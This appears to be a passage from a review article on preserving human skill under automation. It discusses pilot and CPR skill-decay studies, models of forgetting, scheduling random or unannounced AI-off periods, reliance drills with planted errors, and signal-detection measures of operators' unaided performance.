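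An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, deals with this problem because all of the skills went unused for the same length of time. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, had them stop flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

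Casner and colleagues found a possible reason why some pilots keep these skills better than others. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Following what the computer is doing may give pilots some mental practice. But the study had 16 pilots and did not control whose minds wandered, so it is equally possible that weaker pilots find it harder to follow the flight.

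### Pilots who stopped flying

The FAA paid for a more recent study of pilots who had been away from the job. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) had 24 airline pilots fly a simulated route from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown their type of aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier.

The pilots who had been away remembered how an aircraft behaves, what a normal climb or descent looks like, and the terrain around Phoenix. They had more trouble with the details of the automation. Those away longest were more likely to engage the automatic flight systems in the wrong mode, and some could not remember how to select the mode they wanted. Others knew what information they needed but not which page of the flight computer held it. Pilots who had been away were also somewhat slower to gather information,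 combine it and make estimates, and they took five to eight seconds longer to act when air traffic control asked for a faster climb.

These lapses seldom had serious results. All 24 pilots met the height and speed limits on the descent into Los Angeles. Some failures were also unrelated to time away. Half of the pilots wrongly programmed a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits, and current pilots were no better at it than the others. Lubold and colleagues suggest that how well someone first learned a skill may matter as much as how recently they used it.

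Eleven of the pilots who had been away came back five months later. Some took longer to find information or avoided a calculation they had attempted the first time, but performance on several parts of the flight did not decline further. The groups were small, and Lubold and colleagues relied mainly on what pilots said and did, so the findings are better for identifying vulnerable skills than for measuring how much skill people lose.

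The study also provides little evidence about deskilling under automation, because its pilots had stopped flying. A working pilot uses the flight computer every day and has no reason to forget its pages. But working pilots do stop practicing the work the computer has taken over, such as estimating by hand when to descend, and that kind of estimation was among the skills that faded in the pilots who had been away.

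### Which skills fade fastest

A widely cited 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier experiments on skill decay. In general, people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and they lose skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical ones. Most such experiments study complete disuse after training. An operator who supervises a machine all day still sees the process and sometimes thinks about it, so these findings are a better guide to the order in which skills fade than to how quickly an operator will lose them.

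The aviation studies mostly fit this order. Pilots retain steering and instrument scanning well if they once learned them thoroughly. They also retain general understanding, such as how weight affects a climb. They sooner lose specific facts and procedures, mental arithmetic, and the ability to keep track of their position or work out which instrument is wrong. American rules reflect a similar judgement. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot without passengers may navigate by sight in clear conditions after almost two years without flying, but may fly on instruments only after a gap of no more than six months.

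Spotting a growth on a screen is harder to classify because it depends on a trained eye, knowledge of what to look for, and sustained attention. The colonoscopy studies cannot separate these. Attention can lapse in an afternoon, which is too quick for skill decay, while an experienced doctor probably remembers what an adenoma looks like for years.

Manual and cognitive skills are also harder to separate in a control room than in a cockpit. An aircraft responds almost at once when the pilot moves the controls, but an operator who adjusts a slow chemical reactor may wait minutes for the temperature to change and has to predict the result in the meantime. The operator's manual control is therefore partly a cognitive skill, and may fade more quickly than a pilot's steering.

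People may not notice their own loss of skill, because a general sense of familiarity can last longer than memory of the details. One pilot who had been away for more than a year described having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance" to Lubold and colleagues.

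## Does periodic practice preserve skill, and how much is needed?

Supporters of human-only periods expect operators who regularly work unaided to keep more skill than similar operators who do not. An airline or hospital could test this by taking staff who already use the automation, randomly assigning some of them to regular unaided work, and measuring everyone's unaided skill at the start and a year later. If staff chose for themselves, the most motivated might practise most, and nobody could tell whether practice or motivation had preserved their skill.

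No published trial appears to have varied how much practice people get in an automated workplace and then tested their unaided skill. In September 2026, Gan and Gan looked at evidence from medicine, aviation and nuclear power and found none that isolates the effect of changing people's practice on how well they later detect errors unaided. The Polish colonoscopists had plenty of unaided days, but there was no comparison group without such days. Researchers have instead compared pilots whose jobs give them different amounts of practice.

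### Pilots who fly more often

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), the largest of these comparisons, tested 126 pilots from a European airline on an approach flown by hand in a simulator. The autopilot and flight director had failed, the wind was gusting, and cloud hid the runway until the aircraft was 270 feet above the ground. The airline's scheduling department picked the pilots at random, so the study did not attract only those who were confident of doing well.

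The pilots were captains and first officers from the short-haul and long-haul fleets. In the previous 30 days, short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each, while long-haul captains had averaged 3.5 and long-haul first officers 2.4. A long-haul pilot may spend ten hours in the air for one landing, and the two pilots share the landings.

The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent flight practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) reanalysed the same flights in *Stirring the Pot* and found that long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the ideal path as short-haul pilots in the most demanding part of the approach, between 1,000 and 270 feet. Rank and age had only minor effects, although the captains in each fleet were about 13 years older than the first officers.

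An earlier paper from the same project, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues), compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical errors were more than twice as large, both sideways (r = 0.73) and vertically (r = 0.74). Seven captains (26 percent) exceeded the limits that apply in a licence test, compared with two first officers (7 percent). These effects are very large, but comparing the extremes exaggerates how much practice matters among pilots in general. The captains were also 20 years older on average, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of age.

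All 57 pilots had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently did not bring the captains up to the first officers' level. But the captains' last two sessions had concentrated more on command decisions, and the first officers' on manual flying. Deciding where to divert gives a pilot little practice at holding the aircraft on a glide path, so the captains may have needed more manual flying in their sessions rather than more sessions.

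Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, measured manual practice more directly by asking 66 Boeing 737 pilots how many approaches they had flown by hand in the past month. The answers ranged from none to ten. In a simulator, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand tended to hold a steadier airspeed on the approach (r = −0.44, after allowing for total flying hours). Recent practice could therefore account for about a fifth of the remaining differences in how steadily pilots held their speed. Investigators have cited poor speed control in many accidents involving manual flying. Ebbatson's doctoral research also led to a journal article, *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010).

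Ebbatson tested more than 70 measures of flying and found that 12 were significantly related to how many manual approaches pilots had flown recently. With that many measures, a few would probably have reached statistical significance by chance, but in all 12, more practice went with smoother or more accurate flying.

Pilots who seldom fly by hand may lose precision long before they lose basic control. That would reconcile these results with those of Casner and colleagues, whose 747 pilots mostly flew well by hand despite years of automation. Casner and colleagues counted large misses, such as being 300 feet off an assigned altitude, while the European study measured small deviations, most of them within the legal limits. Both the European study and Ebbatson's tested mainly steering and speed control, so neither shows whether hand-flying preserves the ability to navigate without the computer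 or diagnose a faulty instrument, the skills Casner and colleagues found weakest.

### How else these pilots may differ

Routes, seniority, absences and weather affect how often a pilot can fly by hand, but Ebbatson suggests that recent practice also depends on the pilot's willingness to disconnect the autopilot. Several pilots described a "catch 22" in which they risk straying outside the airline's limits if they fly by hand and losing the skill if they don't. A pilot who already flies precisely has less to fear from disconnecting the autopilot, so skill may lead to practice as well as result from it.

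The same problem would arise in a hospital that let doctors decide how much to practise. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a 2026 study of cancer specialists who use AI to plan radiation treatment, quotes a doctor who does at least one plan a week without it and calls this "sharpening the blade". If that doctor planned better than colleagues without AI, the weekly practice might be the reason. But a doctor who makes such a rule probably also reads more, checks the AI more carefully and cares more about the skill, and these could also explain the difference.

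The European study is less open to this objection because how often pilots land depends mainly on their fleet, and the airline sets the schedule. Its weakness is that the fleets fly different aircraft. The long-haul Airbus A340 is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320 and approaches the runway faster, at 154 knots against 137. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and Hoermann expected pilots to fly both with similar precision. But if the A340 is harder to fly accurately, some of the apparent difference in skill is due to the aircraft.

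An airline could settle much of this by testing Haslbeck and Hoermann's recommendation that long-haul pilots also fly some short-haul routes or move between the fleets more often. It could introduce the scheme gradually, draw lots to decide who joins first, and test both groups in the same simulator after six months. The pilots still waiting would be a fair comparison group, and nobody would permanently miss out on practice.

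### Ten minutes of manual control

The closest experiment to a test of human-only periods is the one by Parasuraman and colleagues, described earlier. People who spent ten minutes running a simulated engine task by hand noticed more of the automation's failures afterward. Because the experimenters decided who got the manual period, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the pilot studies are.

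But it measured alertness within a single experiment, not lasting skill. To test retention, the experimenters would have had to bring the participants back months later and see who could still manage the engines with the automation off.

In the experiment, the manual period also worked when only the people who had been monitoring badly got it. If the same is true of skill over months, an employer could test everyone and give extra unaided work mainly to those whose skills had slipped. Nobody has shown this, and the employer would need a reliable test to identify those people.

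### How often people need to practise

Researchers know much more about practice intervals for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths that keep a person alive when their heart stops. Like taking over from a failed machine, CPR is something most people seldom do and must do properly at once, with no time to review beforehand. Training manikins also measure each compression, so researchers can tell exactly how well someone performs.

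*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned people to practise CPR every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, participants did two minutes of CPR with corrections from a visual display and a coach. They repeated this up to three times until their CPR was excellent, which meant that at least 90 percent of compressions had the right depth and rate and let the chest rise fully afterwards.

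In a trial of 167 people, 58 percent of those who practised monthly could perform excellent CPR after a year, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent every six months and 15 percent yearly. The differences between the monthly group and each of the others were statistically significant. Monthly practice took little time, with at most six minutes of CPR per session, but 42 percent of the monthly group still fell short of the standard.

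Over a year, the monthly group had roughly 12 sessions and the yearly group had one, so the trial cannot show whether the monthly group did better because of the shorter gaps or the extra sessions. This may not matter to an employer deciding whether to pay for monthly practice, since monthly practice provides both. But an employer that can afford only four sessions a year needs to know how to spread them.

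Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 American nursing students to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 completed all four. Each session began with a test before any practice or feedback. On the fourth session's test, compression scores averaged 90.0 out of 100 in the daily group, 87.8 in the weekly group, 83.2 in the monthly group and 80.6 in the quarterly group. For compressions, only the difference between the daily and quarterly groups was statistically significant. The gap between those two groups was wider for breaths, where the daily group averaged 88.1 and the quarterly group 68.1.

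These results don't show that operators should do all their practice in one week. The daily group took its last test a day after the previous session, while the quarterly group took its last test three months after. The daily group's score is therefore weak evidence of how much those students would remember months later. The students were also beginners, who benefit from correcting a mistake while they still remember making it, whereas an operator who learned the skill long ago mainly needs to keep it from fading.

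Other CPR research suggests that an interval of several months may be enough, depending on the standard. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six, and concluded that six months may be sufficient. Overall performance averaged about 96 and 95 percent respectively, up from 86 percent at the start. Anderson and colleagues' three-month and six-month groups also had similar results, and only the monthly group did noticeably better. The two trials differ mainly in their standards for adequate performance. Someone can have a high average score and still make too many shallow compressions to meet Anderson and colleagues' standard.

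*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of research on CPR for children, found that most studies held training sessions at least once a month, and that as little as two minutes a month could help. It also reports that many people drop out of frequent training. A hospital might therefore get better results from quarterly sessions that everyone attends than from monthly ones that half the staff skip.

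None of these intervals transfers directly to a control room. Most people do no CPR between sessions, while an operator sees the process every day and may keep some skill by following it. But CPR is a short physical routine with one correct method, and working out why three instruments disagree depends on thinking skills, which tend to fade faster.

### Spacing, feedback and relearning

People usually retain a skill longer when they spread the same amount of practice over time. The common explanation is that recalling something half forgotten strengthens the memory more than repeating it while it is still fresh. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained CPR skills better after spaced practice than after a single session. Lee cautions that the studies varied widely and several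 had a moderate or high risk of bias.

Lee's review also makes the evidence for spacing look more consistent than it is. It lists the 2020 trial by Oermann and colleagues as showing better retention with spaced practice, although the students with the shortest gaps scored highest and the groups never took a test at the same delay after training. *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, a later trial by Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, was better suited to the question. After the four initial sessions, students had a year of refreshers every three months, every six months, or at an interval set for each student by a computer model. Lee reports that personalised schedules improved retention. This makes sense if people forget at different rates, because any fixed interval will be too long for some and shorter than necessary for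 others.

The CPR trials also gave people immediate feedback, which unaided work often lacks. A student who pressed too slowly could see it on a screen and speed up within seconds. Lee found that real-time feedback made compressions more accurate, probably because people find it hard to judge their own depth and rate. A doctor reading scans without AI often gets no such feedback and could repeat the same mistake every week while logging many hours of practice, so two hours of this work may do less to maintain skill than ten minutes on a manikin.

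People who have lost a skill usually regain it faster than they first learned it. This may be why the students who practiced quarterly in the 2020 trial improved despite the long gaps. They presumably forgot some of the skill during each gap, but they relearned it and added to it. Their average compression score, measured before any practice that day, rose from 59.6 in the first session to 68.5, 72.2 and 80.6 in the next three.

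Fast relearning is useful only if there is time for it. When a hospital's prescribing software fails for two days, a doctor may be slow with the first few paper charts and competent within a few hours. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects at 500 feet doesn't have time to relearn. Staff will nearly always score higher at the end of a training session than at the start, so an employer that wants to know whether they could handle a sudden failure should record their first attempt, before any coaching, as Oermann and colleagues did.

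### Why hours are a poor measure

The studies of pilots show that hours of service can be a poor measure of practice. The long-haul captains in the European study had nearly 15,000 flying hours on average, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers, who flew more accurately. In Ebbatson's study, total hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. Those pilots had averaged 25 flights in the past month but had flown only three approaches by hand.

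Certificates can mislead in the same way. All the nursing students in the 2020 trial already held a certificate in basic life support, yet at the first test the groups averaged only 55 to 62 for compressions, below the pass mark of 75, and 16 to 23 for breaths.

The number of landings a pilot has made is only a rough measure of practice, because the autopilot may have flown most of the approach. The shifts that count towards the US minimum practice requirement for reactor operators have a similar weakness. A more useful record would show how many times an operator had done each task unaided, when they last did it, and whether anyone told them how well they did.

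### A simple model of decay and practice

A small calculation shows how the interval between sessions, the rate of forgetting and the value of each session are related. Suppose a fully practised operator scores 100 on an unaided test, someone with no training scores 0, and an operator who does not practise loses 10 percent of their current score every month. A fully practised operator who stops practising would score 90 after one month, 81 after two and 72.9 after three.

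To get back to 100, a practice session has to restore whatever the operator has lost since the last one:

| Months between sessions | Score just before practice | Points the session must restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| 12 | 28.2 | 71.8 |

If the plant needs every operator to score at least 80, operators must still score that high just before a practice session, because the automation could fail that day. Practising every two months would be enough if each session brought the operator back to 100, but every three months would not be, because even after such a session the operator would fall below 80 a few days into the third month.

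Sessions can also be too weak to maintain skill. Suppose the operator's score drops 10 percent each month and each monthly session adds only 5 points. The score after practice falls from 100 to 95 in the first month and to about 86 by the third, when an employer checking the scheme could easily miss that it was failing. After a year the score is 64, and it eventually settles at 50, where the operator loses and gains 5 points each month. In general, the score settles at the monthly gain divided by the monthly rate of loss, so to hold 80 with a 10 percent loss, each session must add 8 points.

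The answer depends heavily on the rate of forgetting, and 10 percent is only an illustration. An operator could go about 11 months without practice before falling below 80 if the loss were 2 percent a month, but only one month if it were 20 percent. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a similar model to studies of four kinds of skill and got rates that differed by a factor of about 25. The motor skills of flying faded most slowly and exam knowledge fastest. These rates are rough because the studies ran over very different timescales, but they make it unlikely that one interval would suit every task.

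People may not forget at a constant rate either. *The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students who had learned CPR. Their average retention was 90 percent after one month, 74 percent after 18 months and 61 percent after 42 months. The model matches the first figure but predicts 15 percent after 18 months and about 1 percent after 42. The study tested students at a single point in time, so some of those who had trained longest ago may have practised since. But if forgetting does slow over time, the model greatly overstates the harm of long gaps, and an early refresher may be worth more than several later ones.

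Gan and Gan use the same kind of model to show that an organisation cannot wait for a failure before it starts retraining people. In their example, staff again lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. To stay above the required level until then, the organisation must start the emergency with 37 percent more capability than it needs. It could start with less if help arrived sooner, or if working by hand during the failure restored people's skill.

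An employer could estimate its own rate of skill loss by testing people unaided several times and recording how much they practised in between, but the tests would need to be large. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures an organisation's capability with a standard error of about 0.8, while the loss over a single period is only 0.37. To distinguish forgetting from chance variation, the employer would have to combine results from many people or wait several periods between tests.

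## Should human-only periods be random and unannounced?

An unaided test means little if the person taking it can choose an easy day. Employers could prevent this by starting human-only periods at random and without warning, but they have to decide separately who or what picks the period (the operator, a fixed rota or a random draw) and how much notice the operator gets. A hospital could draw next month's unaided shifts by lot and then post the list, which would make them random but announced. If a manager switched the software off every Tuesday afternoon without telling staff, the periods would be unannounced, but staff would be able to predict them by the third week.

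Many existing schemes are neither random nor unannounced. Airlines usually let the captain choose when to fly by hand, and the captain can wait for a quiet flight in good weather. The No AI Fridays campaign asks software teams to turn off their AI assistants every Friday. Its website lists one adopter so far, the web-software project htmx.

### What chance adds

Pilots who fly by hand only in good weather still get some practice. But those flights are a poor guide to how well they would cope without the autopilot, because it can fail in any weather.

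Suppose a radiologist has 100 reading sessions, half of them easy and half hard, with the same number of tumours in each session. Without AI she finds 90 percent of the tumours in easy sessions and 70 percent in hard ones, or 80 percent overall. With AI she finds 95 and 85 percent, or 90 percent overall. She has to do ten sessions without AI, and picks nine easy ones and one hard one. Her unaided score is now 88 percent. Her aided score is 89.6 percent, because the hard sessions she avoided are in the aided group. The AI appears to add less than two percentage points when it actually adds ten, and her manager may conclude that she hardly needs it.

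A random draw gives easy and hard sessions the same chance of selection, but this corrects the problem only on average. With ten sessions, about one draw in three will split seven to three or worse. A clinic should therefore wait for more sessions before judging anyone, or draw separately from the easy and the hard ones.

A fixed rota is a weaker safeguard than random, unannounced periods. Staff who know that Friday is unaided can do the awkward work on Thursday, when they still have the automation, and Fridays may differ from other days anyway.

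Employers also need comparable periods if they want to track skill over time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines drift rate as the change in average unaided performance from one AI-off period to the next, divided by the time between them. A fall from 80 to 77 percent over six months is a drift rate of −0.5 percentage points a month. The AI-off periods must contain the same mix of tasks as normal work, or a run of easy cases could hide a loss of skill. The paper applies the measure only in a simulation, which also includes separate tests on harder versions of familiar tasks and on unfamiliar mixes of tasks.

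Random timing matters much less for building skill. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a ten-minute manual period, which helped both when everyone got it and when only those who had been monitoring badly did. Neither schedule was random. An operator who controls the reactor by hand every Tuesday presumably gets as much practice as one who does so on a randomly chosen day, as long as Tuesdays aren't always quiet.

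### What surprise adds

Unannounced periods keep operators from preparing in ways that a real failure would not allow, such as rereading the manual, sleeping well or arriving early to study the process. People who handle a problem well when they expect it can also handle it badly when it surprises them. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that in several fatal airline accidents the pilots had failed to apply skills they had learned in training.

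Ong and colleagues propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI to help "assess readiness to operate safely without automation", so the breaks are a test. To maintain skill, they propose quotas of unaided cases, and they do not suggest that these should be unannounced. They also want structured debriefs in which clinicians reflect on decisions they made with AI. A surprise break followed by a debrief might teach clinicians something, but Ong and colleagues offer no evidence that it would build more skill than a scheduled session. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning, and a posted rota could provide that.

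Hospitals make a similar distinction in emergency drills. *GENESISS 2*, a review of simulation in real clinical settings, found that they mainly used unannounced drills to audit a system or compare performance with a benchmark, and announced drills to train people or improve a service. Unannounced drills make it easier to assess how quickly staff respond and who takes charge. The review also describes a comparison of unannounced drills with drills announced an hour ahead. The two groups of staff did not differ significantly in how much they thought they had learned or how stressed they said they were.

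Unannounced checks do not always reveal more than announced ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for an Australian study, cites a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital inspections were no more effective at detecting quality problems. Employers can also find out which work depends on a tool without surprising anyone. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries while they went without language models for four days. This exposed gaps in how they worked, even though people keeping diaries of the withdrawal would have been prepared for it.

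Australia now requires short-notice hospital inspections, in which inspectors might give 48 hours' warning. The same compromise could work for human-only periods. An operator who learns on Monday that they will work without automation on Wednesday cannot restore a badly faded skill in two days, but can rest, arrange cover and tell the supervisor about anything unusual. The test is therefore safer than an unannounced one, though somewhat less realistic.

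### Withdrawing the tool or faking a fault

The one source that Ong and colleagues cite for their surprise breaks, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), proposes a different exercise, in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI's advice to see whether users catch them. Doctors in a reliance drill believe that the AI is working normally, whereas doctors whose hospital openly withdraws the AI know that they are working without it. Open withdrawal tests unaided skill and a reliance drill tests for automation bias, and a doctor could pass either test and fail the other.

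Hunter and colleagues' main example is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. In perhaps one draft in a thousand, the AI would deliberately include a small but important medical error. The system would block all outgoing email during the drill and immediately tell any doctor who tried to send the faulty draft about the mistake. Repeated failures could lead to a training course. Such errors are easy to produce. When they instructed a language model to mislead, it attributed a sign of a hole in the heart to a narrowed valve, with a short explanation. Hunter and colleagues compare the method to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

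Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures applies here. She was discussing how to keep operators attentive when almost nothing happens. People often suggested giving operators more to detect, but she wrote that if an employer does this by making the computer fail more often, the operator "will then not trust the system". She cited no experiment on that point, but she did cite one that shows how distrust might harm performance. Operators in that experiment performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

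Planted errors distort the record of a good machine more than that of a bad one. If the email assistant makes one serious mistake in 10,000 drafts, planting an error in one of every 1,000 would give doctors 11 bad drafts instead of one. Doctors who judged the assistant by experience would spend far more time checking it than its real record justifies. If it already made 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 drafts, ten more would barely change their impression of it.

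Hunter and colleagues accept that users might become too sceptical, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor, and recommend a debrief after every drill. Telling doctors which errors were planted would let them discount those errors when judging the assistant, but they might still suspect that the next draft contained one. Hunter and colleagues also outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students to see whether one or two drills reduce over-reliance without making students reject good advice, but they report no results.

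An open withdrawal largely avoids this problem, because the AI has not given a wrong answer. But if the screen simply freezes, staff will think the software has crashed and will expect it to crash again, so the screen needs a message saying that this is a planned human-only period and the software is working normally. The message means the employer can no longer test whether staff would notice a failure on their own, but that is safer to test in a simulator.

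### Startle, risk and consent

Losing the automation suddenly might itself make an operator perform worse. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguished startle, the physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and threatening, from surprise, the response to something unexpected. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight simulated flights each. One flight included a lightning strike with a bright flash and loud thunder. In another, the main flight display went black with no noise or immediate danger. The pilots also listened to a series of numbers and had to click once for each odd number and twice for each even one.

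Pilots who said they were more startled took longer to respond to the numbers, but surprise was not significantly associated with response time. The study was small and measured a side task instead of the flying, so it does not show that surprise is harmless. It still supports withdrawing the automation quietly, with a message and perhaps a minute's warning, rather than with an alarm.

Patients and passengers also bear some of the risk. A study of emergency drills gives some idea of the effect of giving staff no notice. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, ran 13 announced and five unannounced drills with a manikin in the resuscitation area of a Quebec emergency department. Volunteers came in before their shifts for the announced drills, while staff had to leave their work for the unannounced ones. An average of 8.4 patients left without being seen in the six hours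 after an unannounced drill, compared with 4.4 after an announced one, a statistically significant difference.

However, the unannounced drills took place at busier times, while most of the announced drills started early in the morning. An average of 3.8 patients had left without being seen in the six hours before the unannounced drills, compared with 0.8 before the announced ones. The number leaving therefore rose by 4.6 around the unannounced drills and 3.6 around the announced ones, a difference that would be hard to detect with only five unannounced drills.

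Unannounced drills were also harder to hold. The hospital cancelled four of nine because nurses were too few or too exhausted to take part. It cancelled four of 17 announced drills, all because of pandemic restrictions. Both kinds revealed about one hidden hazard per drill, such as an equipment problem, so surprise did not help the hospital find more hazards. The staff whom Truchot and colleagues interviewed preferred announced drills, partly because they worried about the patients already in their care. None of the drills took a tool away from staff, so they cannot show how safely staff would treat real patients without AI.

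Staff may dislike unannounced drills even when they know to expect them. *Design of simulation-based medical education* cites a study in which about a third of staff found such drills stressful and unpleasant, although managers had told them that some would take place within a set period. Pilots who already avoid hand-flying because they fear flight-data monitoring would probably resent a secret test even more. An employer could reduce distrust by agreeing the rules with staff beforehand and using individual results only for training, and team averages for everything else.

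Patients should have a say too. A clinic could tell them when they book that its doctors sometimes work without AI, and let them decline. They should decide before the draw, because if worried patients could opt out after learning that their session was unaided, more of the difficult cases might end up in the aided group, making the comparison unfair.

### Drawing up a schedule

A control room might want each operator to work about one shift in 12 without automation. The simplest random method is to give each shift a 1/12 chance of being unaided, independently of the others. Operators can never predict their next unaided shift, but some will wait a long time for it. The chance that an operator gets none in the next 30 shifts is (11/12)³⁰, or about 7 percent. In a team of 20, the chance that this happens to at least one person is about 78 percent.

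Alternatively, the employer can divide each operator's shifts into blocks of 12 and pick one shift at random from each block to be human-only. The longest possible gap is 22 aided shifts, or about a month for someone who works five shifts a week. It occurs when the human-only shifts are the first of one block and the last of the next.

| Method | Longest run of aided shifts | Chance of no unaided shift in 30 | Can the operator predict it? |
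|---|---|---|---|
| Every twelfth shift | 11 | 0 | Always |
| Each shift drawn separately at 1/12 | No limit | About 7 percent | Never |
| One shift drawn from each block of 12 | 22 | 0 | Sometimes |

Blocks are better for keeping people in practice, because nobody can miss out on unaided shifts through bad luck, but they make some shifts predictable. An operator whose unaided shift was the third in the block knows that the next nine will be aided, and one who has worked 11 aided shifts knows that the twelfth will be unaided. If this matters, the employer can add a 1-in-50 chance of an unaided period to every other shift. No shift is then certain to be aided, and the overall rate rises from one in 12 to about one in ten. Unaided shifts should also be assigned to operators rather than dates, so that people cannot escape them by swapping with a colleague.

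The employer should list in advance the conditions that rule out an unaided shift, such as an emergency in progress, a plant start-up, a faulty instrument or too few staff. Truchot and colleagues used such a list to decide whether a drill could go ahead. For reliance drills, Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly choose times that avoid emergencies, or that some doctors could have the power to suspend all drills. They would never run one on a live nuclear command system, because misleading the user there is always too dangerous.

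If a supervisor can cancel an unaided shift because it looks difficult, only the easy ones will remain, which is the bias the random draw was meant to prevent. The supervisor should therefore decide which shifts to exclude before learning the result of the draw, and the employer should compare unaided shifts only with aided shifts that passed the same checks. The comparison will then be fair, but only for conditions in which unaided work is acceptable. The employer needs to use a simulator to test operators' skill in the excluded conditions.

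The employer also needs a rule for ending a human-only period early. At the reactor, the automation might come back on if the temperature strays more than five degrees from its target or any alarm sounds. A supervisor who is not doing the task should watch these limits and have the authority to end the period immediately. In a clinic, the supervisor could see the AI's output on a separate screen and speak up if the doctor missed something, which would protect the patient and give the doctor feedback. The results should include periods that were ended early, because leaving them out would remove the operators' worst performances.

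### Measuring unaided skill

An unaided shift may pass without a fault for the operator to find. Gan and Gan therefore suggest using seeded cases when real errors are too rare, and counting how many the operator catches.

Testers also have to count false alarms, because someone who flagged every case as faulty would catch every error. Gan and Gan combine the two in the sensitivity index, a standard measure from signal detection theory:

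d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. Someone who guesses flags faulty and sound cases equally often, so they score 0.

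A cautious reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound cases has a d′ of 1.645. A more suspicious reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 20 percent of sound cases has a d′ of 1.68. The two are almost equally good at telling faulty cases from sound ones and differ mainly in how readily they raise the alarm. A reviewer who caught 90 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound cases would be much more skilled, with a d′ of 2.93.

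With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the cautious reviewer's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. The expected number of hits is 50, but chance could easily make it 45 or 55, which moves d′ by about 0.13. The expected number of false alarms is five, but it could easily be three or seven, which moves d′ by about 0.21 because z changes steeply near the ends of the scale. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two uncertainties is about 0.25. The reviewer's true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.15. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to catching from about 30 percent to about 70 percent of errors.

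Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, so adding more of those reduces it most. The standard error falls to 0.16 with 400 sound cases and 100 faulty ones, but would fall only to about 0.22 with 400 faulty cases and 100 sound ones.

Even the smaller test is too big for occasional human-only shifts. If testers planted five errors in each human-only shift, and an operator worked one such shift in 12, it would take 240 shifts, or about a year, to reach 100 faulty cases, and the operator's skill might have changed by then. Employers could use human-only shifts to measure a whole team and test individuals separately on old cases.

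Seeded cases test only whether staff catch the kinds of error that someone has planted. Gan and Gan also recommend testing staff on the cases they would face in an outage. If the software fails because the work has drifted beyond what it can handle, those cases will be unfamiliar, and a good score on routine ones may be misleading.

The same method can help distinguish lost skill from deference to the machine. Gan and Gan would score people working with the automated checker, people working without it, and the checker alone. In their model, if people make full use of the checker and its evidence does not overlap with theirs, the squared d′ score for people with the checker should equal the sum of the other two squared scores. In their illustration, the squared score is 2.71 for people alone and 6.25 for the checker, so people with the checker should reach 8.96, which corresponds to catching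 91 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms. If they reached only 7, people might be deferring to the checker, or both might be missing the same errors. A checker that gives only a pass or fail could also cause a shortfall, because its output does not include a confidence level. A low score for people alone would point to a lack of skill.

Retesting the checker on recent work can also show that it has got worse without anyone noticing. The employer would then know it needed its staff's unaided skill, even without an outage.

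### Testing whether practice works

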